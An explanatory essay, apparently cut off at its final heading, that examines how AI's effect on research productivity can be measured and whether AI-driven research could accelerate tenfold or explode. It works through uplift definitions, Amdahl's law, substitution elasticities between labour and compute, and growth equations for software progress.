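# Whether AI Will Make Research Ten Times More Productive, and Whether the Change Could Be Seen Coming

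## What a tenfold gain in research productivity means

Research productivity is the ratio of research output to the inputs used to produce it. This follows the economic definition of productivity used by RAND, the American policy institute. The inputs are researchers' time, their equipment and, increasingly, computing power. A laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries of equal worth in a year, with the same staff, instruments and computers, has doubled its research productivity.

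Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to make research more productive. Researchers in many fields use AI systems to write code, search the literature and analyse data, and this often saves them time. They disagree about how large the gain will become. Some expect it to level off at a useful but ordinary size, much as the gains from earlier software did. Others expect research to run ten times faster or more, perhaps soon. Both sides quote figures for "productivity" that measure different things, so these measures need to be distinguished before the evidence can settle the disagreement.

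### What counts as output

Discoveries are harder to count than hours, salaries and machines. A tally of papers gives a landmark result and a minor note the same weight, and AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. Some researchers therefore count only "breakthrough" papers, which later authors cite often and without also citing the work that came before. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) describes this method, which tracks citation habits at least as much as discovery. The paper also describes a more tangible measure, the output of the pharmaceutical industry, which has declined since the mid-1990s although research spending has grown.

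Patent counts are also a flawed measure, because firms file patents for legal and commercial reasons and nobody can patent a theorem. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, so their solutions can be counted. But the problems differ enormously in difficulty and importance, and people with a new tool will start on the ones it handles well.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors instead chose trends that depend on research and asked how many researchers it takes to keep each one going. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports that keeping that pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, and Bloom and his co-authors conclude that productivity per researcher has fallen by the same factor. By their measure, research productivity in the economy as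 a whole halves every 13 years. The result depends on treating a constant percentage improvement as the unit of output. Counting transistors added per researcher would show a huge rise over the same decades. Both measures are valid, so a claim about tenfold productivity means little unless we know which kind it uses.

For research on AI itself, the usual stand-in for output is a capability score, a model's result on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list problems with these scores. Real research has ambiguous goals and long time spans, which benchmark tasks mostly lack. Test questions can leak into the training data. Models also quickly reach the top of a scale, after which the score can't show further improvement. As one alternative, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing power a model needs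 each year to reach the same score. Needing half as much would be a twofold gain in efficiency. This measure has a natural unit, but it still depends on the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, concluded in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

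### One team, seven numbers

Even with an agreed measure of output, "AI makes us four times more productive" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, discussed this ambiguity in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had just reported that its staff estimated their productivity uplift from a new model, Mythos Preview, at about fourfold. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done, compared with having no AI. Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell what had increased fourfold, and he listed four possible meanings: serial labour acceleration, parallel labour acceleration, current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AIs.

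A hypothetical team shows how much these measures can differ. Its ten members each work 40 hours a week. Before AI, they spend 200 of their 400 hours writing programs and the other 200 choosing questions, reading, meeting and interpreting results. Each program takes ten hours, so they write 20 a week. With AI, each program takes one hour of a person's time. The team still spends 200 hours a week on programs, so it now produces 200 of them, but the rest of its work goes no faster. The table adds three measures to Greenblatt's four.

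| Measure | What one asks | Invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | How much faster does a person write a program? | 10 times |
| Uplift on old tasks | How much faster could the team do its pre-AI week? | 1.8 times |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 5.5 times |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, at everything and without AI, to be as productive as now? | 3.2 times |
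| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff, without AI, would be as productive as now? | 8 times |
| Share of work done by AI | What part of the code does AI write? | 95 per cent |
| Progress speed-up | How much faster does the whole project advance? | 1.8 times |

A tenfold gain is easiest to measure on a single task, but its meaning depends on what is being compared. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for instance, reports a 1.8-fold speed-up on one programming job from using a newer AI model instead of an older one. All the participants had AI, so the figure does not measure the gain over working without it.

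Current work acceleration is 5.5 in this example. Writing 200 programs by hand would take 2,000 hours, and the team's other work takes 200, for a total of 2,200 hours against the 400 that the team worked. But nobody would have written 200 programs by hand, and many of them exist only because AI made them quick to write. The team's old week, with 20 programs, would take 220 hours with AI instead of 400, a factor of 1.8. This figure excludes whatever the team gains by switching to work that AI has made easier. METR (2026), in a May note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, argues that the gain in value lies between the two figures, provided that people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them.

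The gap also widens as AI improves. In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and software changes. If AI doubles the speed of only the software changes, the lower figure is 33 per cent and the upper is 50 per cent. If AI makes them five times faster, the figures are 67 and 200 per cent. So the choice of measure matters more as gains approach the size in dispute.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from his own workplace, such as building a tool that maps all of a project's dependencies, or redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. These tasks have some value, but they are worth far less than the hours they would have taken by hand.

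Serial labour acceleration avoids this problem by comparing the value of the results. In Greenblatt's version, it is the factor at which a company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it has no AI but its people do everything, including meetings and thinking, that many times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates a tenfold value by imagining each researcher in a time-warp bubble, living through ten days for every day outside. For the invented team, the answer depends on how much the 180 extra programs are worth. The table uses the rule from METR's example, in which value is the square root of programs times other work, so ten times the programs makes the week's work worth about 3.2 times as much. The figure would be higher if the extra programs were more useful, and would fall towards the old-task figure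 if they were useless.

A reader of Redwood Research objected to this measure because very fast people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it. Writing code by hand would still take relatively more effort, so they would do a different mix of work. That is true, and it makes the question hard to answer with confidence. But the same reader thought the two labour measures were better than current work acceleration and the share of work done by AI, because those ignore the change in what people work on.

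Adding people to a team speeds up research less than making each person faster by the same factor, because people have to coordinate, they duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates the last point with a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because someone must find each improvement, put it in place and test it before the next round. The table assumes that a team eight times as large would get about 3.2 times as much done. On that assumption, "AI is worth eight times our staff" and "AI makes us three times as fast" describe roughly the same gain.

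The share of work done by AI is the easiest figure to misread, because it doesn't measure how much faster people work. If AI writes 95 per cent of the code, people are not necessarily twenty times as productive. In another Redwood Research piece, Greenblatt guessed that even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, engineers would gain much less than tenfold and probably less than twofold, since AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code. A reader doubted this because good organisations hold developers responsible for what they add to the shared code, so its quality would have to have dropped sharply. That is a reason to doubt that most AI-written code is junk, but sound code can still be worth little, as in Kwa's examples.

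The project as a whole speeds up less than its labour does, because it also needs equipment or computing power, and the invented team has no more of either than before. If labour and equipment matter equally, a 3.2-fold labour acceleration speeds up the project only about 1.8-fold. Kwa draws the same distinctions for Anthropic, where an eightfold rise in code output might correspond to a researcher uplift of about 2.5-fold and a still smaller overall speed-up.

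People also conflate these notions in practice. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and, in several wordings, how much more value they produced with it. One wording asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as replacements. The median answers were threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value.

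### A higher level and a rising rate

A modest gain is anything from tens of per cent to about a doubling. A tenfold gain could be in a single task, in researchers' labour or in overall progress. Tenfold gains on single tasks are already ordinary in some kinds of programming. A tenfold gain in researchers' labour is a much larger claim, but it would not necessarily transform the pace of a field. Cotra thinks AI may have to speed up labour roughly tenfold just to double overall progress at an AI company, while Greenblatt puts the requirement nearer fivefold. With a tenfold gain in overall progress, a field would make what used to be a year's progress about every five weeks.

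It also matters whether the gain happens once or keeps growing. Suppose a field makes 100 findings a year. After a one-off tenfold gain it makes 1,000 a year and stays there. If its productivity doubles every year instead, it makes 200, then 400, 800 and 1,600, passing tenfold in the fourth year and a thousandfold in the tenth. Yearly doubling looks like a modest gain for the first year or two.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction for the whole economy, using three inventions as examples. The light bulb raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it. Once everyone had it, that growth stopped, though output per hour stayed permanently higher. The electric dynamo sustained growth for longer because it kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The compound microscope raised growth by making research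 more efficient, which lowered the cost of new discoveries. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

The microscope case can be confusing because the level of research productivity affects the rate at which knowledge grows. A single, permanent rise in research productivity is already a large gain, since knowledge accumulates faster from then on, at least until new ideas become harder to find. But research productivity has risen only once. For it to keep rising, the tools of research have to keep improving faster than the problems get harder.

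Research on AI gets special attention because a better AI model is both a product of that research and one of its main tools, so each improvement can help to make the next. A better microscope, by contrast, helps biologists a great deal but microscope makers only a little. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers and forecasters discussed whether something of the kind has begun. According to the report, leading AI companies already use their newest models internally before releasing them. Some observers see this as the start of the process Good described. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets, which helped programmers and accountants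 without setting off an explosion. AI is helping to improve AI in either case, and the dispute is over whether each round of improvement adds more than the last.

### Two questions

The first question is whether a tenfold gain will come, either in researchers' labour or in the progress of whole fields, and whether it would stop there. The second is whether anyone could recognise it beforehand, and the workshop participants were not confident that anyone could. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data may fit both views.

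Even a change already under way is hard to recognise. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. METR also wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

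Anthropic had also set an early-warning threshold, a level of speed-up that would trigger further precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its criterion for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. Cotra, who read METR's findings that same week, thought Anthropic had already met that criterion.

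## How faster tasks add up to faster research

The invented team finishes its old week's work only 1.8 times faster with AI, because half of that work goes no faster than before. The part of a job that stays slow limits how fast the whole can go. This rule is called Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about computers in 1967.

### Amdahl's law

Take a job that used to last one unit of time. AI speeds up a fraction f of it by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − f, while the faster part now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up, S:

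S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For the team, f is 0.5 and s is 10, so S is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | Overall speed-up if AI does it 10 times faster | Limit if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to handle at least 90 per cent of the work, and at exactly 90 per cent it would have to do its share instantly. An AI that works a hundred times faster than people would need to handle about 91 per cent, and one that works twenty times faster about 95 per cent. If it works only ten times faster, it has to do everything. Here f is a share of the time people spent before AI, not a count of tasks. A laboratory can automate nine of its ten procedures and still be far from 90 per cent if the tenth used to fill most of the week.

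If AI automates research at a steady rate, most of the speed-up comes near the end. Suppose that each year AI takes over another tenth of the original work and does it instantly. The whole job goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, ten times as fast after nine, and twenty times as fast halfway through the tenth. Every year removes the same amount of old work, but that amount is a growing fraction of what remains, so the speed-up can look modest for a long time and then climb steeply. If AI cannot take over the last fifth of the work, however, the speed-up stops at fivefold. Someone who saw only the speed-up over the first eight years could not tell which of these would happen.

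The slow part of the work can also grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that once Claude was writing much of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which still leaves people plenty to check.

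### When people change the mix of work

Amdahl's law treats a job as needing its parts in fixed proportions. Research is more flexible than that. When code becomes cheap, researchers write more of it and use it in place of other things, for instance by simulating ten designs instead of thinking hard about which one to simulate. Economists describe such trade-offs with production functions, which are formulas that give the output for any combination of inputs. The simplest common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

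Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Here Y is the value of the research, C the amount of code, O the amount of other work, and β the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is one half, doubling only the code multiplies the value by the square root of two, or about 1.4. More code can raise the value without limit, but a tenfold gain from code alone would take a hundred times as much code.

The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is more general:

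Y = [β C^ρ + (1−β) O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new quantity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When code becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work that researchers use rises by about σ per cent. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, and at very high values the inputs are interchangeable. When σ is below 1, more code can raise a team's output only up to a ceiling set by its other work.

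Kwa uses this function to work out the uplift U that follows when AI makes coding g times faster and researchers divide their time as well as they can:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, which gives the lowest uplift of any member of the family. If people spent half their time coding and now code ten times faster, the uplift is 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.3 at σ = 0.5, 3.2 at σ = 1 and 5.5 at σ = 2. We therefore cannot estimate well how much more research people do from how much faster they code unless we also know σ, and nobody knows it for AI research.

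### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. The company says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

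In July 2026 Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise would mean for research if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Cobb–Douglas then gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result changes little with σ.

| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
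|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold increase in code implies nearly the same total gain whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because the amount of code already reflects how people chose to spend their hours. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), people want only so much of it, and they would produce eight times as much only if coding had become some 23 times faster. Coding would then take 17 per cent of their time, and they would do two thirds more of everything else. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), people would shift towards coding until it took 83 per cent of their time, and their other work would shrink to a third of what it was. The extra code is worth more in the second case, but the loss of other work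 nearly offsets the difference.

Part of this agreement is luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e squared), and eight is close to that. At a fiftyfold rise in code, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 7.1 if σ is 1, so the method will become less informative as gains approach the size in dispute. The result also depends heavily on the share of time spent on coding. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of the shares that people he asked found reasonable. A share of 30 per cent would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70 per cent would give 4.3.

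The eightfold figure also counts against the simple form of Amdahl's law. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output of code, because it would only double the time available for other work. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, but this assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. Someone convinced that code and other work are hard to substitute for each other could instead conclude that much of the new code is a waste.

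A line of code in 2026 is probably worth less than a line in 2024, partly because AI tends to write wordy code. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Adjusting for the middle estimate of 1.83, which Kwa himself calls sketchy, reduces the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. He doubts that wordiness can explain much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code when code per person began climbing from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

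AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters. When Kwa models the two separately and gives high-stakes code only the cube root of the speed-up, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 with the correction for wordiness. He also thinks the barely useful code from Cadillac tasks could be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. If half of the new code were worth almost nothing and the rest took 1.5 times as many lines as it should, the eightfold rise would really be 2.7-fold, and the uplift would be 1.6. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3 there would raise the original uplift estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above two, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

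### From labour to progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments, and in AI research the experiments run on expensive chips. Greenblatt's April piece for Redwood Research contains a rule of thumb for this step. It takes the speed of research on algorithms to be a Cobb–Douglas function of L, the serial labour acceleration, and E, the factor by which experiment compute grows:

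speed of algorithm research = L^0.55 × E^0.45

Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt credits them with about two thirds of it and the growth of training runs with the remaining third, which faster researchers do nothing to speed up. That gives:

progress speed-up = ⅔ × L^0.55 × E^0.45 + ⅓

With compute fixed, speeding up labour tenfold makes algorithm research 3.5 times faster and overall progress about 2.7 times faster. Making overall progress ten times faster would require algorithm research to go 14.5 times faster, which would take roughly 130 times the labour.

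The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, and the consequences differ enormously.

| Exponent on labour | Progress speed-up from tenfold labour | Labour needed to double progress | Labour needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 3.7 times | 46 times |
| 0.55 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 130 times |
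| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 21 times | 7,400 times |

Greenblatt also warns that the formula may be quite different once the inputs change by orders of magnitude, and he trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. With thirty times the labour, the central version gives 4.7 times the progress. The figure of 130 is well outside the range he trusts, so it's better to read it as "a great deal" than as a forecast.

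Anthropic appears to give labour less weight. In April it estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff were reporting. If that means a fortyfold labour acceleration, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe and thinks fortyfold labour would much more than double progress.

Company accounts could narrow the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that a firm spending its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input, and each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put labour's exponent nearer 0.3 than 0.55. But the salary share reflects the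 value of hiring more researchers, and making existing ones faster is worth more, so the share probably understates the exponent Greenblatt needs.

Companies also do not publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models as research workers. The last item has become important because AI workers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

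In practice compute grows, and Kwa puts the rate at about threefold a year, or tenfold in roughly two years. If labour and experiment compute both rose tenfold, overall progress would be seven times faster under Greenblatt's rule. Research productivity would rise less than sevenfold, however, because the company would be paying for ten times as many chips. The sevenfold figure also assumes that ten times the inputs produce ten times the research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that this is not guaranteed, because research teams can duplicate each other's work.

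### How far labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb–Douglas function, so it puts no limit on how far labour alone can speed up research. If σ between labour and experiment compute is below one, there is a limit, and it might be less than a tenfold gain. This matters because the supply of labour could grow enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Ignoring losses from working in parallel, a thousandfold rise in labour would make algorithm research about 45 times faster under Greenblatt's rule. With σ near 0.7 and equal weights on labour and compute, it would be only about five times faster.

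The value of 0.7 describes how easily workers and machinery replace each other in American manufacturing. Writers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quantifies this objection before arguing against it. If compute is fixed and matters as much as research labor, the manufacturing figure caps the pace of software progress at about six times today's, no matter how many researchers there are or how brilliant they are. Estimates from across the economy imply caps from twofold to a hundredfold. The cap exceeds tenfold only if σ is above about 0.77. These caps are lower than the ones for coding at the same σ because researchers can use time saved on coding for other work but cannot turn it into chips.

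Davidson thinks the economic estimates overstate how much scarce compute would limit research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to capital varied about twofold, whereas here it would vary by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, but AI labour would become smarter and faster as well as more plentiful. And firms usually find substitution easier in the long run, once they have reorganised around whatever is abundant. With plentiful labour, a company could design experiments better, stop failing ones early and run more of them at small scale. Davidson finds a cap below tenfold implausible, and his preferred range for σ, between about 0.83 and 1, implies a cap of at least thirtyfold. That range is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, based on which caps seemed believable to him after talking to AI researchers.

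Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which implies that they were substituting compute for researchers. On this reading σ is about 2.6, and compute is not a bottleneck.

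But researchers may need large experiments more than raw compute, because an idea that works in a tiny model can fail in a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counted experiments as large as the company's own training runs instead of raw compute. Those runs have grown so much that the price of one such experiment has risen sharply, and faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, as people do with something they can't replace. The analysis estimated σ at −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would bring no extra progress.

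So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations from four companies. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second analysis, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

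Forethought had already argued against the idea behind the second analysis. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that can be run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This seems a strong objection to σ near zero, although the number of researchers rose greatly in the same period and may have made up part of the loss. More recently, Chan and colleagues concluded that the evidence is mixed and that the answer depends on whether experiments must keep growing with training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and with more effort they might learn to do it better.

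In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers, who also have much less time. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress. If having fewer and slower researchers would hurt that much, they argue, then a huge and fast automated workforce should help correspondingly. The inference is reasonable for small changes to the workforce but weaker for large ones, because today's companies could be near the point where labour stops being the scarce input. It would be a coincidence if they were, but their researchers already complain of too little compute.

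An experiment could settle more of this than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues, who also judge Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, suggest that a company randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they propose varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

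### The range of tasks and the quality of machines

Other fields have their own scarce inputs, from telescope time to laboratory animals. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) offers a model meant for any of them. In the model, a laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Machines can improve by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the ones they already do. A bottleneck parameter determines how much the weak steps hold back the rest. Jones mostly sets it to a value that corresponds to σ = 0.5.

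In the United States, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If the machines behind that third became infinitely good at their present tasks, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones calculates 2.25, because the laboratory could use the money saved on those tasks to pay for more people. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks and the rest still need ordinary instruments and buildings, the speed-up falls to 1.44. Giving machines more tasks without improving the quality of their work does not achieve much more. If machines that now do half of all research tasks took over the other half at their present quality, research would again go 2.25 times as fast.

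If machines were infinitely productive, taking over a quarter of the tasks that people now do would make progress four times faster, and taking over 90 per cent would make it 225 times faster. For a tenfold gain, AI has to take over at least half of the human tasks, no matter how good it is. At 60 per cent, machines would also have to become about a hundred times more productive, and at 80 per cent about ten times. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. This is Jones's answer to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Those geniuses would not bring a tenfold gain in a field where more than half of the human tasks need hands and instruments.

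The 50 per cent threshold is much lower than the 90 per cent in Amdahl's law because the model assumes that a laboratory can move money to the tasks people still do. This is also the model's most optimistic assumption. To reach 225-fold, a laboratory would have to spend its entire budget on the last few human tasks, hiring many more people for them at the same wage and losing nothing to coordination.

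In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the parameter that sets the strength of the bottlenecks for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to the value Jones uses. But their estimates come from how researchers of differing ability combine in teams, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. He expects AI's effect to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, a superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously, while in drug development or particle physics the same AI might speed up progress only modestly.

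## Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, so each improvement might bring the next one sooner. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

Loops of this kind are common. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Most such loops never come close to runaway growth, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an ordinary feedback loop from two more demanding ideas, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can keep it going with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other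 outside input. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No real quantity can do that, so the term describes a formula that holds until some limit intervenes.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rises steeply while research productivity falls across a range of industries, products and firms, as with Moore's law. For the American economy as a whole, it found that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, as *Below the Surface* (2026) reports. Growth stayed steady only because research effort kept growing too.

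*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that some economists dispute this, arguing that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that technology has become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. Other researchers have criticised these explanations. Bloom's unit of output, a constant percentage improvement, is in any case the right one for a feedback loop, because doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, however efficient the software was before.

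Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, took an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If chips could have done the research themselves, each improvement would have supplied much more new effort than the next one needed.

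### The growth equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the contest with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, progress slows down, because two copies need 3 months to write six papers and four copies need 4.5 months to write eighteen. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Between these cases, the pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

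Economists express the same idea in an equation:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is the research effort, δ is a constant and A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times faster. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 29 per cent unless the effort rises.

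As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This requires that:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so anyone with good historical data on both can estimate it.

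Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth gets faster as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. It slows down if r is less than 1 and stays steady if r is exactly 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

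| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | about 300 days | about 150 days | about 120 days |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after about nine months. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent more time, but AI would still become about 30 times more efficient within a year. Forethought guessed in 2025 that the capacity of leading AI systems was growing by a similar amount each year from better software and more hardware together.

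While r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, λ affects how sharply. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 0.3 in place of λ, obtained by multiplying 0.6, for duplicated work, by 0.5, for the share of software progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. Each doubling then takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, or 9 per cent more if r is 0.7. With a first doubling of one month, the explosive case would take about two and a half years to reach infinity instead of nine months.

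### Estimates for AI software

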